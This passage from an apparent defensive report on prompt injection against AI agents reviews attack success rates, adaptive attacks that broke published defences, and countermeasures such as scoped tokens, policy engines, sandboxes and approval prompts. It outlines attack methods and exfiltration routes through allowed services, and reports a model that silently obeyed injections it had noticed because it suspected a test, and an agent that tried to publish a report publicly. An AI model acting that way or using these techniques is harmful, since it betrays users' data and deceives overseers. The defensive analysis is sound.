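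Reasoning made this worse for Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token, but it helped three others that use only some of their parameters for each token. The notes were not attacks, and a model that acts on an editor's note might still refuse to send a contract to a stranger. But the attacks that are hardest to detect, like the email in EchoLeak, also read like ordinary office writing.

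*CoDeL* (2026), another study of training against injection, suggests that larger models might notice earlier that a job is going wrong, but might also be more easily swayed by instructions that sound like compliance rules. This is conjecture, because the experiments covered only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

#### Adding to the task or replacing it

An informal experiment by one independent tester suggests that compliance also depends on the type of request. A user asked a model about the weather, and the tool's answer contained an extra instruction. In one version, the instruction was to add a code to the reply, and in another, it was to reply with only the code. Across 96 trials of each, models followed the first instruction 88.5% of the time and the second 34.4% of the time. They followed a more forceful version of the second 38.5% of the time, so tone made little difference.

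If this holds more widely, it helps explain why a capable agent can be useful to its user and an attacker at the same time. An attacker who wants a contract gains nothing by stopping the morning summary, so the agent can complete both tasks.

The result deserves much less weight than the larger studies. The write-up is preliminary, and the forum it was submitted to rejected it automatically under a rule against AI-written text. The tester ran each version only six times per model. The scoring also favoured the adding instruction, because a trial counted as a success if the code appeared without a warning, which is almost exactly what that instruction specified.

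The same experiment suggests that noticing an attack is not enough to stop it. One model with 397 billion parameters identified the injection in its reasoning in 62 of 86 trials, but it followed the instruction in 39 and never warned the user. In some trials it concluded that it was being tested and guessed that obeying would earn a pass. An injection in a real mailbox would look less like a test, so the model might behave differently there.

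## Why a low attack success rate is not enough

An attacker who fails to fool the office assistant with one email can send another, or target every other employee who uses the same assistant. Most of the comparisons between models report success rates for single attempts, which understate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

### The chance over many attempts

Let p now be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, not the yearly probability in the expected-loss formula. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If every attempt has the same chance and no result affects the next, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

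P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.5%, the rate for the best model in the second Gray Swan competition, and the attacker makes 200 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. It passes 50% at the 139th attempt. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing, and an attacker could email every employee of a 200-person company in one morning.

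Cutting p from 0.5% to 0.05% still leaves a nearly 10% chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. To keep that chance below 1%, a developer would need a p of about 0.005%, or one success in 20,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that p is that low, a tester would need to run about 60,000 attempts without a success.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula overstates the danger when some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never in the other 19, the average is still 0.5%. After 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the vulnerable one and failed in the rest, so the overall success rate is 5% instead of 63%. Defenders can lower the figure further if they notice the failed attempts and block the sender.

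Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect. If an attacker starts with a 0.5% chance of success and gains half a percentage point with every revision, the chance of at least one success passes 65% within 20 attempts. At a constant 0.5%, it would be less than 10%. Attackers who email a stranger's agent often can't see why an attempt failed, so they learn more slowly. But anyone who can get an account with the same product can test attacks on their own copy and send only the version that works.

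Some developers' tests cover both single and repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a graphical interface. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Opus 5 system card, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. The last column of the table below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

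| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same benchmark, so they are the only pair for which the table shows how much one model improved on the other. In every row the measured figure is lower than the formula's, a gap that differences between scenarios would produce. Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Opus 5, since the formula would give 2.2% even for a true rate of 0.15%.

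The Opus 5 figures also allow a rough estimate for 200 attempts. If each block of 15 attempts has a 2.0% chance of success and the blocks are independent, 200 attempts, or just over 13 blocks, have about a 24% chance of at least one success. Differences between scenarios can only lower this figure, so the chance should be between 2% and 24%, although an attacker who learns from earlier attempts could exceed that range.

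A flattening curve offers a company only limited reassurance. It suggests that the testers' attacks all failed in some scenarios but succeeded in others. The company may not know which kind its own assistant resembles, and an attacker can concentrate on the vulnerable ones.

### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic also tests its models with safeguards, the extra protections it runs around them in its products. It found that improved safeguards in Claude for Chrome cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and from 12.0% to 2.4% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Haiku with the improved safeguards therefore had a lower attack success rate than Opus without them.

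VentureBeat reports that in an adaptive test of Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, Gray Swan's attack tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Safeguards were much less effective for Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen, where they lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards, so a developer's best figure may be a poor guide to the product a customer uses.

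The largest recent improvement is in the browser. Anthropic measured attack success rates without safeguards of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5. Both models used extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. That result must include safeguards, since the rate without them was above zero.

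This is the strongest evidence that developers can nearly close the gap, but it comes from only 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence. That limit may not hold against real attackers, because they do not choose web pages at random.

The ranking of models changes with the test. In the browser without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did best, with attacks succeeding 0.93% of the time, compared with 29.7% for Mythos 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.6% of cases against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. Among the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison on that benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark did best at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 20.0%. The benchmark belongs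 to Gray Swan, but Anthropic published these figures about its competitors.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document, so the Opus 5 figures are a reasonable guide to the newer model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same family, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a graphical screen.

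### Whether developers expect a complete solution

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who calls Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and very hard to attack successfully. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the newer model as even more resistant. Both Cherny and Anthropic are comparing a model with earlier ones, and neither promises that attacks will stop working.

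*AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated method for finding injections, describes a growing view among researchers that developers can contain the weakness but are unlikely ever to eliminate it. One reason for this view is David C's argument that a language model has no boundary between instructions and data. Another is that published defences have often failed once attackers had time to study them.

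### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against fixed lists of known attacks, or with automatic methods not adapted to the defence.

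The researchers' attacks all follow the same cycle. The attacker proposes some text, tests it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to propose something better. They ran this cycle in four ways:

- **Gradients:** software uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help. The researchers found this less reliable than working with the text directly.
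- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacking model writes candidates and the researchers adjust its weights according to how well they work.
- **Search:** a language model repeatedly varies the most promising candidates, in a process modelled on natural selection.
- **People:** more than 500 participants in an online competition tried to beat the defences by hand.

Ten of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

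| Defence | How it works | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's request | 96% |
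| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret after reading the text | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the job again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Two other defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

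MELON shows how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. It relies on an injected instruction causing the same tool call whether or not the user's request is present. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the request is present. The researchers' search found such instructions quickly once they gave it a description of the defence.

On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

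These rates do not predict what would happen to a real mailbox. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. In the tests of detectors, the attack received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger sending email would not normally see. A search can also make many tries at one task, so its results should be compared with the developers' repeated-attempt figures, not their single-attempt ones. The researchers tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the table cannot be used to rank them.

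The results undermine the use of a low success rate on fixed attacks as evidence of security. Meta-SecAlign's 2% attack success rate was measured on a list of known attacks that did not include the ones that beat it. *AutoPI* cites a separate study in which attackers with full access to the model's internals raised the success rate above 50% against all eight agent defences tested. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks. They add that an experiment can fail to break a defence but cannot prove that it is robust.

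### Training on a larger pile of attacks

If training on fixed attacks fails, a developer can use an automated attacker to find new ones and train the agent on those, as OpenAI does for its browser agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that more successful attacks produce a stronger agent and found little support for it.

Two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were run against two small models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

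The researchers then trained separate copies of each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised training taught the agent to copy the actions of one that had not seen the injection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Finally, they attacked every trained agent with three methods it had not met in training, and counted the tasks that fell to the most successful one:

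| Model and training | Hijacked tasks after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked tasks after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four settings. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly calls this a small test. Two of the three differences are only one or two tasks, and for Llama the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks against 1,671). The third difference, eight tasks, is large but could still be chance in a sample of 40. Both agents were also trained, so the comparison does not show that training on more attacks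 made an agent worse than no training. The result is good evidence that a bigger collection does not guarantee a safer agent, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

He and colleagues suspect that the attack tools kept reusing the same techniques. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can earn further rewards by rewording that trick. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, not technique. To check for repetition, the researchers had language models break the attacks down into techniques and score, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds. Nobody has checked this scoring against human judgement, and the researchers do not claim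 that repetition is the only cause.

#### What PIPETTE improved

The paper's own system, PIPETTE, gives its attacking model an extra reward when a successful injection uses a technique not already in the collection. On Qwen3-4B it collected 8,299 injections, more than either of the other tools, and its score on unseen attacks reached about 0.60. When agents were trained with the same two methods, those trained on PIPETTE's collection were the safest in all four settings, with one to eight of 40 tasks hijacked. So a large collection can help if it is varied.

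PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's request. During training, the software compares how likely each part of the agent's output would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection or to obey it. It then rewards the parts that are more likely under the first instruction. This feedback is more precise than a single score for the whole task, which would treat giving up and obeying the attacker as equally bad.

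The researchers tested the complete system on the same 40 tasks with two attacks that revised their text over roughly 250 attempts:

| Model | Most successful attack before PIPETTE | Most successful attack after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before training, so these gains did not come from excessive caution. Qwen3-4B's completion rate rose from 61.86% to 64.95%, and the other models stayed within about one percentage point of their original scores. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the two smallest models.

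The 40 tasks were ones on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe a stress test, not typical use. The attacks learned from the agent's responses, but they ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters and had no instructions designed to exploit PIPETTE's method. One attack, a version of the search by Nasr et al., succeeded 12.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with the 96% Nasr et al. reported. The two tests differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that a stronger attacker might also do better against PIPETTE. He et al. expect that a larger budget may raise the rates.

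### The argument that scale alone does not suffice

The case against relying on a larger model combines this evidence with the earlier points about authority:

1. A useful agent has to read text that strangers can write.
2. A model ignores instructions in that text because it has learned to, and a learned habit can fail on wording that its training did not cover.
3. Larger and more capable models still fail on some wording, and they do not consistently fail less often than smaller ones.
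4. An attacker can make many attempts, revise them and choose the most vulnerable target.
5. One success can be enough to use all the agent's authority, and for some agents that loss would be unacceptable even once.

So a larger model is not enough for those agents. Something other than the model has to prevent the attack from causing that loss.

The claim about learned habits is well supported, but it does not establish that attackers will always find a failure with reasonable effort. A model might fail so rarely that nobody ever discovers how. The claim about larger models therefore has to rest on measurements, and new measurements could overturn it. The rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, which shows how quickly the results can change.

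Still, the rapid improvement need not have come from size, since PIPETTE made models safer without adding parameters. As with Gemini 3 Pro, people outside the company cannot tell how much of Opus 5's improvement came from greater capability and how much from training against injection.

The conclusion also does not apply to an agent with very little authority, such as an assistant that reads only public newsletters and cannot send or change anything.

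### The objection that people make mistakes too

Attackers also deceive people. An employee may open a false invoice or send a confidential file to someone posing as a colleague. Companies tolerate a small rate of such failures because the employees' work is worth more than the losses. On this view, it is unreasonable to expect an agent to be perfect. The company is safer with the agent as long as attackers fool it less often than they fooled the person who used to do the job, so a better model would be enough.

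This is a serious objection, because a rule that allowed no risk would forbid almost all useful software. But agents differ from employees in two ways that matter here. First, employees have different habits and knowledge, so a message that fools one may not fool the next, while a thousand assistants running the same model and harness share many of the same weaknesses. Second, an attacker can practice on a private copy of the model, but not on a particular accountant. Attacks can also transfer between models, as they did after the second Gray Swan competition. Losses may therefore come all at once, whereas a company that budgets for human error usually expects them to be spread out.

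Companies also limit what employees can do, rather than relying on good judgement alone. A clerk who can enter an invoice may need a manager's approval to pay it, and a new employee does not usually get access to every contract. These controls are a large part of why a company can survive an employee's mistake. The comparison with people therefore supports similar limits for agents, including limits on which shared files the office assistant can access, even if its model has a low attack success rate.

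Zero risk is the wrong standard, and reducing p has real value. An agent may well be safer than a person with the same limits, but this can't be determined from the developers' figures, which include no human comparison. The number of serious attempts matters too, and Google and Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns in their web searches. A company whose agent faces few attacks and could do little damage may reasonably decide that a good model is enough protection. As attack success rates fall, this will become a reasonable choice for more agents, but companies should base it on the success rate for repeated, adaptive attempts against their own kind of product.

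## Limiting the tools and access tokens

The principle of least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to most software. A payroll program does the same job every month, so an administrator can work out its permissions once. An agent's job changes with every request, so if a developer sets its permissions once, those permissions have to cover everything a user might ask for. The office assistant therefore has access to shared files and a calendar, even though it never uses them for the morning summary.

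### Granting access for one task

The developer can instead grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards. For the morning summary, the assistant could read the inbox for the few minutes the job takes, but could not send or delete anything. An attacker who hijacked it would gain only that temporary read access.

AWS's *Agentic security* recommends giving every agent its own identity, with temporary credentials of limited scope. A separate identity lets a company trace what the agent did and suspend it without locking out the user.

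Default settings can give agents too much access. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a starter toolkit for AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. The toolkit's default permissions were so broad that an attacker who hijacked one agent could read the memories of other agents in the same AWS account and use every code interpreter there. After Unit 42 reported this, AWS added a warning about the default roles to its documentation.

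### Narrowing an access token

Many services issue access tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited use of an account without revealing the password. AWS gives the example of a restaurant app that emails invitations to the user's friends. The process has four steps:

1. The app sends the user to an authorisation server, which issues access tokens for the email account. The app names the scopes it wants, such as "contacts.read" and "messages.send".
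2. The user signs in there and approves those scopes.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token that covers them.
4. The app attaches the access token to each request, and the email service refuses any operation outside its scope.

An assistant that only summarises mail would request a scope for reading mail but not one for sending it. The mail service would then refuse an injected request to send a message, even if the attacker had completely fooled the model. But the service decides which scopes exist, and its only scope for reading mail may cover the whole mailbox. AuthZed, which sells permission software, points out that OAuth scopes do not determine access to individual resources.

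If the user has already granted broad access, the harness can exchange the broad access token at the authorisation server for one with fewer scopes and a shorter life. AWS supports such exchanges for agents through Cognito, its sign-in service. The harness has to keep the broad access token where the agent's commands cannot read it, or an attacker can take it.

A stolen access token is less useful to an attacker if it expires quickly. The npm token that Cline failed to revoke still worked eight days after the company began replacing its credentials. If it had expired after an hour, it would have been useless to the intruder by then.

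An authorisation server can also bind an access token to one service by naming that service in the token. Any other service should then refuse it. This stops a dishonest calendar tool from using its token to open the user's files, but it does not limit what anyone holding the token can do at the calendar service.

The strongest protection against access token theft is a broker, a separate program that holds the token. The agent's tools send requests to the broker without the token. The broker checks each request, attaches the token, forwards the request to the service and returns only the result. If the broker runs on another computer, or under a user account whose files the agent's shell cannot read, an injected command cannot copy the token. A hijacked agent can still misuse the token by making any request the broker allows.

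### What the MCP specification requires

MCP has its own rules for access tokens. The current version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dates from 28 July. It makes authorisation optional, so an MCP server can comply with the standard and accept requests from anyone. A server that does use authorisation over a web connection should follow this process:

1. The client, which is the part of the harness that talks to the server, sends a request without an access token. The server refuses it and should list the scopes the client needs.
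2. The client sends the user to the authorisation server and specifies which MCP server the access token is for.
3. The user approves, and the authorisation server issues the access token.
4. The client attaches it to the header of every request, never to the web address.
5. The MCP server checks that the access token was meant for it.

The specification requires each access token to be bound to one server but only recommends least privilege. If the server does not list the scopes needed for a request, the client requests every scope the server advertises. The advertised list is meant to be minimal, but a careless developer can put every permission on it.

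The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts an access token issued for another service and passes it on. If a client gave an MCP server an access token for the mail service to forward with each request, anyone who obtained that token could contact the mail service directly. The Model Context Protocol project explains that this could bypass safeguards such as rate limits and traffic monitoring. Under the current rule, the client holds an access token that works only at the MCP server, and the MCP server needs a separate one for the mail service.

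The rule does not limit how much the second access token permits. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent could reach private repositories because the user's access token covered them. The same leak could occur with two correctly bound access tokens if the second covered every repository.

Permissions can also build up during a session. When an access token lacks a scope, the server reports what is missing, and the client should request a new access token with all the earlier scopes plus the missing ones:

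new scopes = earlier scopes ∪ missing scopes

The symbol ∪ means everything in either set. If the user asks the office assistant to send one reply at nine o'clock, it may still have permission to send when it writes the summary at ten. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that keeping earlier scopes suits long tasks that need more privileges as they go on. A developer who wants access to end with each task has to discard the access token and start again.

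Tools on the user's own computer often use a different type of connection. Under the specification, developers should take credentials for this connection from the environment. If the agent also has a shell, an injected command may be able to read those credentials. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security guidance warns about the theft of stored access tokens, and a broker would address that risk.

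WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, says that developers have had to name the target server since June 2025, but that many still omit this step and the server's own check. A company therefore cannot assume that a tool follows these rules just because it uses MCP.

### Checking every tool call

An access token that allows sending mail normally allows sending it to anyone. To restrict messages to one colleague, a developer needs a policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes this idea as treating the model's outputs as proposals rather than commands.

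A simple policy for the office assistant could have two rules. The assistant may list unread messages in the inbox, and it may send a message if the user is the only recipient. The policy engine blocks everything else. An injected request to email a contract to a stranger matches neither rule, so the harness never makes the call. If the policy instead listed forbidden actions, the developer would have to anticipate every dangerous call, as Tymshare would have had to anticipate every sensitive file.

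#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) tested a policy engine whose rules a language model writes for each task. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient. The engine applies forbidding rules before allowing ones and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message so that the agent can continue with the user's task.

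In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. To do so, the agent has to summarize recent mail and send the summary to the user on Slack, a chat service. One recent message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

1. The policy-writing model reads the user's request and allows only a search for the email with the list.
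2. After the agent reads the list, the model proposes rules that allow reading recent mail and posting on Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes restricting posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. The agent reads the hostile message and tries to forward the inbox. No rule allows sending email, so the software blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary.

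The hostile message might also persuade the policy-writing model to allow email. To catch this, Progent compares the old and new policies without using a language model. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, makes the comparison. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow unless someone, or some setting, approves.

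On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% figure with software that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The policy-writing model therefore had to propose sensible rules by itself, and the figure does not measure the protection that approval gives. Even the first policy reduced attack success to 2.5% when it was written before the agent had read any outside content and then left unchanged. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would never approve a malicious recipient. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so that reviewer would have had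 few decisions to make.

The researchers also tried three adaptive attacks, including text that told the policy-writing model to allow the attacker's tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. This is a good result, but Nasr and colleagues put far more effort into breaking other defences. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still lists the update step among Progent's weaknesses, because hostile tool results may cause that step to relax the rules.

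Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. The researchers removed two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, which tried to steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. Progent also does not check the text that the agent writes to the user. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine tools.

A shell is especially hard to restrict this way, because one tool with one argument can do almost anything. This may explain why the adapted version of Progent in INFUSE did not measurably reduce attack success. According to a summary by AWS News Feed (2026), AWS advises narrowing permissions for each tool call and restricting general-purpose tools such as shells, because agents can use them to bypass MCP servers.

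#### The SANS and AWS guidance

In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse and three other AWS specialists published guidance for companies that run agents, together with Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they call refusing tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for agent security. They recommend two existing policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. They say high-impact actions should go to a person however confident the system is, while low-impact actions with high confidence can run unattended.

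They also advise searching company data with the user's own permissions and filtering the results before they enter the context. Like the permission check on the salary database, this would not stop the hostile email. The company can limit destruction by keeping backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach. Software should automatically suspend an agent that crosses a set threshold. The company should then revoke the agent's credentials, block outgoing traffic, disable its tools and restrict its data.

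The guidance is professional advice without test results, and AWS sells products for this work. The case for refusing calls by default does not depend on who wrote the guidance, because a call that the policy engine refuses cannot cause harm, whatever led the model to issue it.

Services also need to verify the information in an agent's requests. In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026) describes an attacker convincing a fictional AI travel agent that a payment has gone through. A rule that allows bookings would let the resulting request pass. The booking service can prevent the fraud by checking its own records for the transaction before it issues a ticket.

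### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is often the most important limit for an agent with a shell. It works even when a policy engine cannot predict what a command will do. The developer lists the folders that commands can read or change and the network destinations they can contact, and the operating system or a separate network filter blocks access to everything else.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that 16 let users set boundaries of this general kind. The coding agent Aider had no sandbox, while Codex could run in a container without network access. A sandbox protects only the systems that its settings keep the agent from accessing. Wang and colleagues attribute Replit's deletion of a live database to settings that gave a development task write access to the production system.

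Strict settings take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A coding agent without network access cannot download a missing software library, and a user who runs into this problem several times a day may turn the sandbox off.

A list of permitted destinations blocks the simplest theft, in which a command sends a file to the attacker's server. But the list usually permits a whole website rather than particular accounts on it. If a coding agent may contact GitHub to fetch and publish code, an attacker can use an injection to make it publish a secret in a public repository, then read it there. The network filter allows this because the connection goes to GitHub. EchoLeak used a similar gap, sending data out through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

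An agent can misuse its access even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. Anthropic has since given the check information about whether a code repository is public, private or trusted, because a command that is routine in one repository can leak data in another.

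An attacker can also put an access token for their own account in the injected text. The agent could then upload a file to that account on a permitted storage service. A broker can prevent this by removing any credential the agent supplies and attaching only the user's. The developer must still ensure that the user's account has no folder that outsiders can read.

### Human approval

Human approval can stop harmful actions that fixed rules allow, because a user may know that a supplier's bank details have not changed or that a colleague never asked for a contract. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 products ask for approval while the agent works. This protection depends on the user reading the request, understanding it and noticing that something is wrong.

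Users often stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of them in Claude Code, but that figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

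The testers worked in a test environment, without their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly anyway. Anthropic published the results to support a change in its own product, but other evidence also points to fatigue. In the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

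Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions run by its customers and other users start with permission checks bypassed.

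#### What the prompt leaves out

In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information. It typically showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing the proposed action, its target and parameters, the evidence behind it and its expected side effects.

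Showing the user where data came from matters because a harmful action can look normal. Suppose the office assistant asks the user to approve entering an account number in a payment form. If the approval request shows only the number, the user cannot tell that it came from a stranger. Adding that the number came from the body of an email from an outside address gives the user a reason to stop.

The harness should take this information from its own records instead of asking the model to explain. An agent that has mistaken forged data for genuine data, as coding agents did in the agent data injection attacks by Choi and colleagues, would probably base its explanation on that data, and a user who relied on the explanation would repeat the agent's mistake.

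Refusing one request may not end the attack, because agents typically look for another way to complete the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* also reports that agents sometimes went beyond the task while staying within their permissions, and no permission prompt appears for an action that the rules already allow.

#### Fewer prompts or an automated reviewer

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejections may reflect poor plans rather than closer attention, but the difference supports requiring approval only for rare actions with serious effects. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* adds that each approval should expire, cover a limited scope and supplement fixed rules rather than replace them.

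Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each tool call. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In the study with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the classifier with human review would have raised the total to 943.

Auto mode is better than an inattentive user, at least on those commands, but it still missed one in nine. It relies on a model's judgement, so it does not give the guarantee of a fixed rule. In a separate test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 7% after Anthropic had improved it.

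Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer. But this is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's Codex, where a comparable feature reduced attack success on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so neither result shows how the reviewers would perform against attacks designed to fool them.

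### The mail assistant before and after

The office assistant's developer can now remove every tool and permission that the morning summary does not need. The mail service may not offer a scope for unread messages alone, so the developer sets limits in several places.

| Access | Before | After | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read, send and delete | Read unread messages in the inbox | Access token for reading; policy engine for "unread" and "inbox" |
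| Shared files | Read and overwrite | None | Access token |
| Calendar | Read, invite and cancel | None | Access token |
| Contacts | Read | None | Access token |
| Summary | Text, links and images | Text without web addresses | Harness |
| Credential | Long-lived, stored with the harness | Expires after ten minutes, held by a broker | Authorisation server and broker |

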